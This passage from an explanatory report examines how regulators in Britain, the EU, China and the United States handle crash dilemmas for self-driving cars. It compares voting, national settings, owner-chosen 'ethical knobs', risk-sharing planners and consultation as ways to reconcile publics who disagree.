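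In a true dilemma, minimising harm would seem to mean saving the larger group. But like the German act, the draft doesn't settle whether a car may turn towards someone who was safe. It also doesn't ban weighing personal features. Under Principle 7, cars should show consideration around both children and older adults, which is useful in ordinary traffic but not when a car can avoid only one of them. If cars spared the young, people protesting on behalf of pensioners might cite Principle 6, though the department's examples of road-user groups are cyclists and pedestrians, not age groups.

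The department left out the ability to drive without human monitoring because it considers this implied by the other principles. It prefers to deal with cyber security and explainability elsewhere in the regulations, and leaves seatbelts, passengers' wellbeing, software updates, co-operation with investigators and learning from incidents to other rules. Of these omissions, explainability matters most for crash dilemmas. The British public overwhelmingly wants companies to be able to explain what their cars did, and a regulator will need such explanations to find out which crash rule a car was following.

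Some people wanted a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department rejected this partly because the first fleets will be too small to prove that they have met it. The problem is easy to see with deaths, which are rare. If human drivers kill r people per mile, the chance that an equally dangerous fleet drives n miles without killing anyone is about

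e^(−rn).

This falls to 5% when rn is about 3. Suppose that human drivers kill one person per 100 million miles. A fleet would then have to drive about 300 million miles without a death before its record was unlikely to be due to chance. The department cites Waymo research on 56.7 million driverless miles in the United States, up to January 2025, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers had. Such crashes are common enough to compare over that distance. Crash dilemmas are probably much rarer than deaths, so accident statistics are unlikely ever to show which rule a fleet follows. Regulators would have to find out from the software or tests.

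### What the British public expects

The department also paid for research that gave participants time to think, unlike almost every survey of crash dilemmas. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) describes it as deliberative research, in which people learn about a subject, hear different views and discuss trade-offs before forming an opinion. The research involved six workshops in three places.

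Participants moderately supported the "careful and competent" standard. They liked it better once they understood that it was higher than the standard of an average driver, since the average includes people who are tired, distracted or drunk. Many found the phrase ambiguous. They found it easier to describe good driving as behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and choosing a suitable speed, than as a number of accidents. One suggested the advanced driving test as a benchmark, and others liked the idea.

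The draft principles follow these views fairly closely, since they describe how a car should behave and set no target for collisions. Some of the public may still want more, as the earlier survey of British and American adults suggested. The consultation cites research by DG Cities that found a standard above "careful and competent" could significantly increase public support. The department decided against a higher standard because nobody had defined one that officials could measure, and because it might delay cars that would save lives. It also wanted to keep British rules in line with the UN's.

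The workshops have a clear advantage over a website as a way of consulting the public, because participants could ask what a phrase meant and change their minds. But six workshops can't establish what share of the country holds a view. They were also about how safely the cars should drive, so they provide no evidence on whether people would want a car to spare a child after discussing the question.

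Britain may also interpret "careful and competent" differently from other countries, so a car could meet that standard more easily in one country than in another. The department says the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a test for a simpler system that keeps a car in its lane. The authority compares the system with a driver good enough to begin training as a driving examiner, which is a demanding interpretation of the phrase.

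### China and the United States

China is writing its own national regulation. Its representative told a UN meeting in January 2026 that the regulation builds on the draft global rules and adds more detailed provisions to fit the national system (record reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, 2026). The record contains no mention of a Chinese crash rule, but its description of the regulation is brief. The Moral Machine results would be a poor guide to the content of any such rule, because the preferences of Chinese visitors to a website have no legal force.

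In the United States, the individual states have written most of the law on self-driving cars. Kirchmair found in 2023 that neither they nor the federal government regulated crash dilemmas. Arizona is typical. Its 2021 law lets companies carry passengers and goods without a human driver if they first give the authorities a plan for how police and other officers should deal with the car. The car must obey traffic law and, if its driving system fails, reach a "minimal risk condition". This is a state that makes a crash less likely when the car can't finish its trip, such as being stopped at the side of the road, so the requirement isn't a rule for dilemmas.

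Federal work since then has also concentrated on safety procedure. In July 2026, NHTSA began asking for comments on new voluntary guidance for manufacturers, and the comment period is due to close in July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs lists possible chapters, including ones on safety cases, safety management, roadworks, remote assistance and what a car should do after a crash, but none on choosing between victims.

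### Agreement on procedure

The table applies the European and British texts to particular decision rules to show the remaining gap more clearly. It covers only explicit legal rules, not what a court might infer from a constitution or human rights law.

| What the car does in a crash dilemma | Germany and the EU | Draft British principles |
|---|---|---|
| Spares a child and hits an older person because of their ages | Forbidden | No explicit rule |
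| Always puts its passengers first | Forbidden | Hard to reconcile with Principle 6 |
| Saves the larger group | Not settled | Seems to fit Principle 6 |
| Stays on course | Not settled | Not settled |
| Chooses at random | Not settled | May conflict with Principle 5 |

Lawmakers agree much more about safety procedure than about ethics. The United States, Japan and France all welcomed the draft global rules in January 2026, although they belong to three different country clusters in the Moral Machine results. They could agree partly because safety cases and audits don't require a government to say whose life should come first. On crash choices themselves, Germany and the EU agree on two prohibitions. The ban on using personal characteristics conflicts with the public's preference for sparing the young, while the other is compatible with its mild preference for sparing pedestrians.

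Even the procedural rules involve moral choices. A regulator who looks only at overall risk will accept a car that makes pedestrians less safe, which a regulator who examines each group separately might reject. The choice between these two approaches will probably affect many more people than any rule about children and pensioners, and hardly any of the surveys include a question about it.

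## Can one framework serve publics that disagree?

Voting is the obvious way to turn many opinions into one rule, and some of the Moral Machine researchers helped build a system that holds such a vote. But someone has to make several contestable choices before counting the votes.

### A vote on every crash

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18.3 million Moral Machine choices by 1.3 million people. Their system has four steps:

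1. Collect each voter's choices between pairs of outcomes, about 14 per person.
2. Use those choices to learn a model of the voter. The model gives a weight to each of 23 features, such as the number of girls in a group or whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. Adding up the weighted features gives each outcome a score, and the model predicts that the voter will usually prefer the higher score.
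3. Average the weights of all the voters to get a single model.
4. In a dilemma, score the possible outcomes with the averaged model and choose the highest.

The third step averages the models because a car has no time to consult all 1.3 million. In 3,000 test dilemmas, the averaged model picked the same outcome as an estimate of the full vote 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% of the time with ten. The average is therefore a good substitute for the vote, but the test didn't examine whether the vote gives morally right answers or whether 14 choices are enough to learn what someone thinks. In a simulation with known preferences, 30 choices per voter produced the right winner 84% of the time, and 100 choices did so 92% of the time.

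Noothigattu and colleagues would use the vote only when a dilemma has no technical or legal solution, but they are still proposing to automate decisions. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) points out that Edmond Awad had called the Moral Machine purely descriptive. But he and two other Moral Machine researchers also worked on the voting system. John Harris's complaint about deciding moral questions by poll therefore applies much better to this system than to the original experiment.

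Averaging voters' weights can also give a different result from a majority vote. Suppose one voter gives sparing a child a weight of +3, and two others give it −1 each. The average is about +0.33, so the car spares the child, although two of the three voters would usually choose otherwise. The high match with the full vote suggests that such reversals are rare in the Moral Machine data.

Minorities have a more persistent problem, which *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) analyses using a population of two groups, each with its own shared set of weights. In this model, the smaller group wins less than its share of the disputed cases, and the shortfall grows as the groups' preferences move apart.

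Their model treats each group's weights as an arrow. Let φ be the angle between the two arrows and ψ the angle between the majority's arrow and the average. The minority then wins ψ/φ of the disputes. For a minority of 30%,

tan ψ = 0.3 sin φ / (0.7 + 0.3 cos φ).

If the groups disagree about half of all cases, φ is 90° and ψ is about 23°, so the minority wins 26% of the disputes. If they disagree about five cases in six, φ is 150° and ψ is about 19°, so the minority wins 13%.

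This assumes that everyone answers honestly. If people can exaggerate, the majority can move the average wherever it likes. Feffer and colleagues show that whenever the majority and minority settle on strategies that neither wants to change, the majority wins every dispute. Visitors to the Moral Machine had little reason to exaggerate, but voters in an official poll would. Following one randomly chosen voter would remove that reason and give minorities proportionate influence, but chance would decide whose morality the cars follow.

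### Counting people, countries or objections

A vote across borders also requires a decision about what counts as one vote. The Moral Machine's national samples vary so much in size that a simple average mostly reflects the countries where the website was popular. Correcting for population would still leave a political choice, as an example with three invented countries shows.

| Invented country | Population | Put children ahead of everyone | Put children ahead of the very old only | Ignore age |
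|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 million | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| B | 25 million | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| C | 15 million | 10% | 30% | 60% |

If every person has one vote, the number who want to put children ahead of everyone is

0.80 × 60 + 0.20 × 25 + 0.10 × 15 = 54.5 million.

That is a majority of the 100 million people, so children come first.

If every country has one vote, the result changes. Suppose A and C each prefer the middle option, which puts children ahead of only the very old, to the other's favourite. B and C then vote for it over putting children ahead of everyone, and A and B vote for it over ignoring age, so it wins both votes two to one.

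Now suppose that any use of age needs every country's consent. C refuses, so the cars ignore age. This result depends on the rule that applies when countries fail to agree. If the cars put children first until every country agreed to a change, A could veto the change and keep that rule.

All three procedures are defensible, and each produces the result a different country wants. The UN's vehicle agreements count votes by government rather than by population. That may be acceptable for rules on brakes and data recorders, but it is harder to defend for deciding whether a car should spare a child over a pensioner.

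### A common minimum

Regulators can avoid some of these votes by banning certain grounds for choosing victims and leaving everything else open. The case for a ban is that people agree more about what a car should ignore than about what it should do. When a survey lets people decline to choose, for example, few want a car to consider gender. A ban also lets a manufacturer sell the same software everywhere. The European Union already has such a ban.

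The main objection is that a ban doesn't specify where the car should steer. It also settles the dispute over age by overruling everyone who would put children first, a large group in every country researchers have studied.

In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović goes much further and proposes removing every rule that lets a car choose one life over another, including rules that count lives. Part of the argument is that sacrificing one person to save several treats that person merely as a means, which is wrong even if a majority approves. The rest concerns side effects, which a thought experiment by John Harris illustrates. A computer picks healthy people at random, and doctors kill them for their organs, saving two or more patients each time. Even someone who cares only about the total number of lives might reject this lottery because everyone would live in fear of it.

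The comparison with cars is weak on this point because few pedestrians would be terrified by a rule that made them slightly safer overall. A car without ethics settings would still follow some decision rule, such as staying in its lane, but that rule doesn't require comparing people, which may be what Bracanović mostly wants to avoid.

### National settings, and a drive from Germany to France

Each country could instead set its own crash rule. If each of the three invented countries followed its own majority, 72 million people (48 + 15 + 9) would live under the rule they prefer, compared with 54.5 million under the most popular single rule. Real countries differ much less than these three, so the gain would be smaller.

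The main objection is that cars cross borders. Consider a family that drives from Freiburg to Strasbourg in a self-driving car. Germany is in the Western cluster of the Moral Machine results and France in the Southern one, where the preference for sparing the young is stronger. A car approved under the EU's 2022 regulation can't respond to that difference, because the regulation bans weighing people by personal characteristics in both countries. But it leaves the number of victims open. Suppose that Germany told cars never to swerve into someone who was safe, and France told them to save the larger group. (Both rules are invented.)

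The simplest approach is for a car to follow the rule of the place where it is, as with speed limits. If each car instead followed the rule of the country where it was registered, a French car and a foreign one on the same street in Strasbourg could treat the same pedestrian differently, and French voters would have no control over the foreign car's rule. A rule based on place is harder to apply at borders. On a bridge over the Rhine, a car might start an emergency manoeuvre in Germany and hit someone in France. The two governments would have to agree on which moment determines the rule, and the car would have to record its position at that moment.

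The maker would have to certify that both settings work, that the car switches between them at the border, and that an update to one leaves the other unchanged. It would also need a default for when the car can't tell where it is. A German official might have to approve software that does something in France that is illegal in Germany. The work grows quickly. If countries answer three yes-or-no questions differently, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible configurations to test.

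Under a rule based on place, a German tourist walking in Strasbourg is treated the same as local pedestrians. She had no vote on the French rule, but the same is true of French speed limits. The family in the car may have more to complain about, because their own car's priorities change when they cross the border, within an hour of home, and they may not know it. Giving visitors the treatment they would get at home would be worse, because the car would have to guess each pedestrian's nationality, which is the kind of personal feature the EU wants it to ignore.

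National settings are therefore workable, but they need a lot of certification for something that may almost never happen. They make more sense for ordinary driving, such as how much room to leave a cyclist, where local habits differ and the rule matters on every trip.

### Letting the owner choose

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, would leave the decision to the person in the car. Their simplest knob has three settings. On the altruistic setting, the car always sacrifices its passengers to save others. On the egoistic setting, it always protects them, and on the impartial setting, it minimises deaths. If no passenger is in danger, the knob has no effect and the car minimises deaths.

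A more realistic version is a dial that gives the passenger's life a weight x and a pedestrian's life a weight 1 − x. The car multiplies each weight by the probability of death and chooses the smaller result. Suppose that x is 0.6, that swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger, and that continuing has a 90% chance of killing a pedestrian:

swerve: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30
continue: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

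The car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk were 70%, continuing would score 0.28 and the car would continue, although an impartial car would still swerve.

A legal argument supports the knob. In many legal systems, a driver who kills someone to save her own life can plead necessity, but a programmer whose life isn't in danger may have no such defence. Contissa and colleagues argue that if the passenger sets the knob, she may regain the defence. She might still have to pay compensation, and selfish settings should cost more to insure.

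Contissa and colleagues also recognise that the law would have to limit selfishness. If a pedestrian is certain to die unless the car swerves, the car will still continue whenever swerving would give the passenger a risk of death above (1 − x)/x. With x at 0.95, that threshold is about 5%, so the car would kill the pedestrian to spare its passenger a 10% risk. They leave the limit to each legal system, which brings back the problem of national settings.

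The main objection is that pedestrians don't get to choose the setting. Gogoll and Müller, whose argument Bracanović quotes, add that owners would end up worse off too, like the four neighbours in the earlier example, because even people willing to sacrifice themselves would eventually switch to selfish settings. Gogoll and Müller propose a mandatory setting for every car: "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

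Bracanović objects that a mandatory setting moves a moral decision from the individual to the state. This objection would be strong if owners were risking only their own lives, but someone who turns the dial to 0.95 is mostly deciding about other people's lives. A more serious, practical worry is that a mandatory rule would put buyers off, though the evidence for this comes mainly from what people said in 2015.

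Surveys of Australians offer some indirect evidence on moral settings for autonomous vehicles. In 2021, Rafiee, Breakey and colleagues showed 516 adults six crash dilemmas for *People’s Perception and Expectation of Moral Settings in Autonomous Vehicles*. They explained the legal position in each and included random choice as an answer. Random choice was the most popular answer in five of the six, chosen by roughly 47% to 58% of participants. The exception was a case in which the car could seriously injure a motorcyclist in a helmet instead of killing someone.

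In a dilemma between a passenger and an innocent bystander, 26% of people who already owned a partly automated car wanted to save the passenger, compared with 12% of everyone else. If early buyers of self-driving cars resemble these owners, they would choose more selfish knob settings than the public would like. But respondents judged which outcome was acceptable, not who should choose the setting, so the survey can't show whether Australians want a knob.

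In a later paper, Rafiee, in *Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, turns what appear to be the same answers into a single policy. A car should:

- prefer injury to death
- confine harm to the people who caused the danger
- avoid actively killing anyone
- choose at random if these principles give no answer

Random choice was the most popular answer, but the policy uses it only as a last resort. The policy would also kill three passengers to save one pedestrian who was crossing legally, although more than half of participants wanted a random choice in that dilemma and the rest split almost evenly. A regulator who adopted this policy because Australians supported it would overstate the support the survey found.

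### Sharing out risk instead of choosing victims

Regulators could also stop writing crash rules and regulate how cars distribute danger in all their driving. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built software that does this. Many times on each trip, it

1. generates a set of possible paths and estimates the risk that each path creates for every road user
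2. sorts the paths by validity, setting aside any that exceed a maximum acceptable risk unless nothing better is available
3. gives each remaining path a cost, based on risk, comfort and progress
4. follows the cheapest path for a moment and starts again

The software estimates the harm from a collision using speed, mass, the angle and area of impact, and whether the person is inside a vehicle. It ignores age and gender.

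Besides the maximum risk, four principles determine the risk part of the cost function: lowering the average risk, reducing differences in risk between people, avoiding the worst possible harm to anyone, and giving less weight to risks faced by people responsible for the danger. Someone must set a weight for each of the first three, and the fourth shares the first one's weight.

An invented example with only the first two principles shows what the weights do. On path 1, the passenger's risk is 1 in a million and a cyclist's is 5 in a million. On path 2, each person's risk is 3.5 in a million.

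| | Average risk | Difference | Cost with equal weights | Cost if difference has a tenth of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 3.4 |
| Path 2 | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

With equal weights, the car takes path 2 and protects the cyclist. If equality gets only a tenth of that weight, the car takes path 1.

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. They ran all three in 2,000 simulated scenarios, weighting the ethical principles equally. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical planner gave pedestrians and cyclists clearly lower risks than the selfish one, while adding little risk for the car. The crash results were less conclusive. Pedestrians and cyclists suffered about the same total harm under both planners, but there were few crashes, and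 the other road users never reacted to the car, which is also why the researchers left the responsibility principle out of the test.

That principle would revive the disagreement between countries over jaywalkers, because a pedestrian who breaks traffic rules would count for less.

The principles can also conflict. In an example from Contissa and colleagues, a car can continue, with a 90% chance of killing one pedestrian, or swerve, with a 60% chance of killing each of three passers-by. Continuing means 0.9 expected deaths and swerving 1.8, so a car that minimises expected deaths continues. A car that protects whoever is worst off swerves, because the highest risk anyone faces is then 60% instead of 90%. But someone equally likely to be any of the four people would have a 22.5% chance of dying if the car continued and 45% if it swerved. That is a good reason not to decide only by protecting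 whoever is worst off.

Tolksdorf and colleagues raise a different problem, that the planner estimates risk only from the car's own point of view. A self-driving car overtaking through another driver's blind spot may detect that it has enough room, but the other driver doesn't know it is there and might move across. Their own planner tries to estimate this risk. At one simulated junction, it waited for another vehicle, while a planner that accounted only for its own risk turned first.

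Rules about risk have two advantages over crash rules. They apply on every trip, so regulators can check the results, and people seem readier to accept a small extra risk than a certain death. But these rules don't remove the disagreement between publics, because someone still has to choose the weights. Geisslinger and colleagues suggest that countries, cultures or even individuals might choose different weights, but had not yet asked road users what they wanted.

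### Consulting, explaining and monitoring

The last design lets companies and governments choose the rule but regulates how they choose it. They would have to consult the people affected, publish their reasons and report who gets hurt.

Consultation can reach choices that look purely technical. A car's vision software never knows for certain what it sees. In an example from Chan, Dardashti and colleagues (2022), in *What Should AI See?*, it gives a patch of an image a 60% chance of being street and a 40% chance of being a dog. Standard software picks the likelier label, which treats all mistakes as equally bad. If mistaking a dog for street is twice as bad as the reverse, the expected costs are

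answer "street": 0.4 × 2 = 0.8
answer "dog": 0.6 × 1 = 0.6,

so the software should answer "dog". Between 2019 and 2020, Chan and colleagues collected 5,045 proposals from the public for how bad different mistakes are. Answers differed significantly between groups, and the differences affected how reliably the software detected pedestrians close to the car. The researchers neither recommend using the numbers in real cars nor advise against it. Even so, the exercise exposed a moral choice that engineers usually make by default, and software that is too anxious about missing people will brake for things that aren't there.

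A smaller, better-informed group may be more useful than a million website visitors. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a Pittsburgh charity that asked a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff how to allocate donated food. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the resulting models predicted their choices with about 90% accuracy. A regulator could do the same with cyclists, parents, disabled people and taxi companies, though someone would still have to decide how many people to include from each group.

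The main objection to duties of this kind is that a company can consult everyone, explain itself clearly and still adopt a bad rule. Monitoring would reveal some bad rules for everyday traffic, for example through a rise in cyclists' injuries, but hardly any for crash dilemmas, which are too rare to produce a clear pattern in the data.

### What each design settles

| Design | Disagreement it resolves | Disagreement it leaves |
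|---|---|---|
| Pooled vote | Gives an answer in every dilemma | Whose votes count, and what minorities are owed |
| Common minimum | Whether cars may use gender, status or age | Whether numbers count, and whether a car may swerve into someone who was safe |
| National settings | Differences between national majorities | Differences within each country, and what happens at borders |
| Owner's choice | Differences between owners | Conflict between owners and people outside the car |
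| Mandatory harm minimisation | Conflict between passengers and pedestrians | Objections to sacrificing one person for several |
| Rules on risk | Who bears everyday danger, once someone has set the weights | What the weights should be, and whether rule-breakers count for less |
| Consulting, explaining and monitoring | Whether people can find out about a rule and challenge it | What the rule should be |

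Most of these designs are compatible, so one framework could use several of them. Countries could share a ban on using personal features in these decisions and a requirement that no group of road users ends up in more danger than before. Each legislature could consult the people who use its roads, decide how to weigh the remaining risks there, and report the injuries that follow. Owners could choose how gently their cars brake in ordinary traffic but could not change how much weight the cars give to strangers' lives.

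This framework would give people who want cars to put children first only part of what they want, through extra caution near children. It also wouldn't settle whether a car may turn towards one person who would otherwise be safe in order to save several others. Countries could set different rules on this, which would create complications for cars crossing borders, as on the road to Strasbourg, or they could agree on a single default such as braking in lane. A single default seems the better choice for now, because it is easier to certify and doesn't depend on the car counting people correctly in the last second before a crash.
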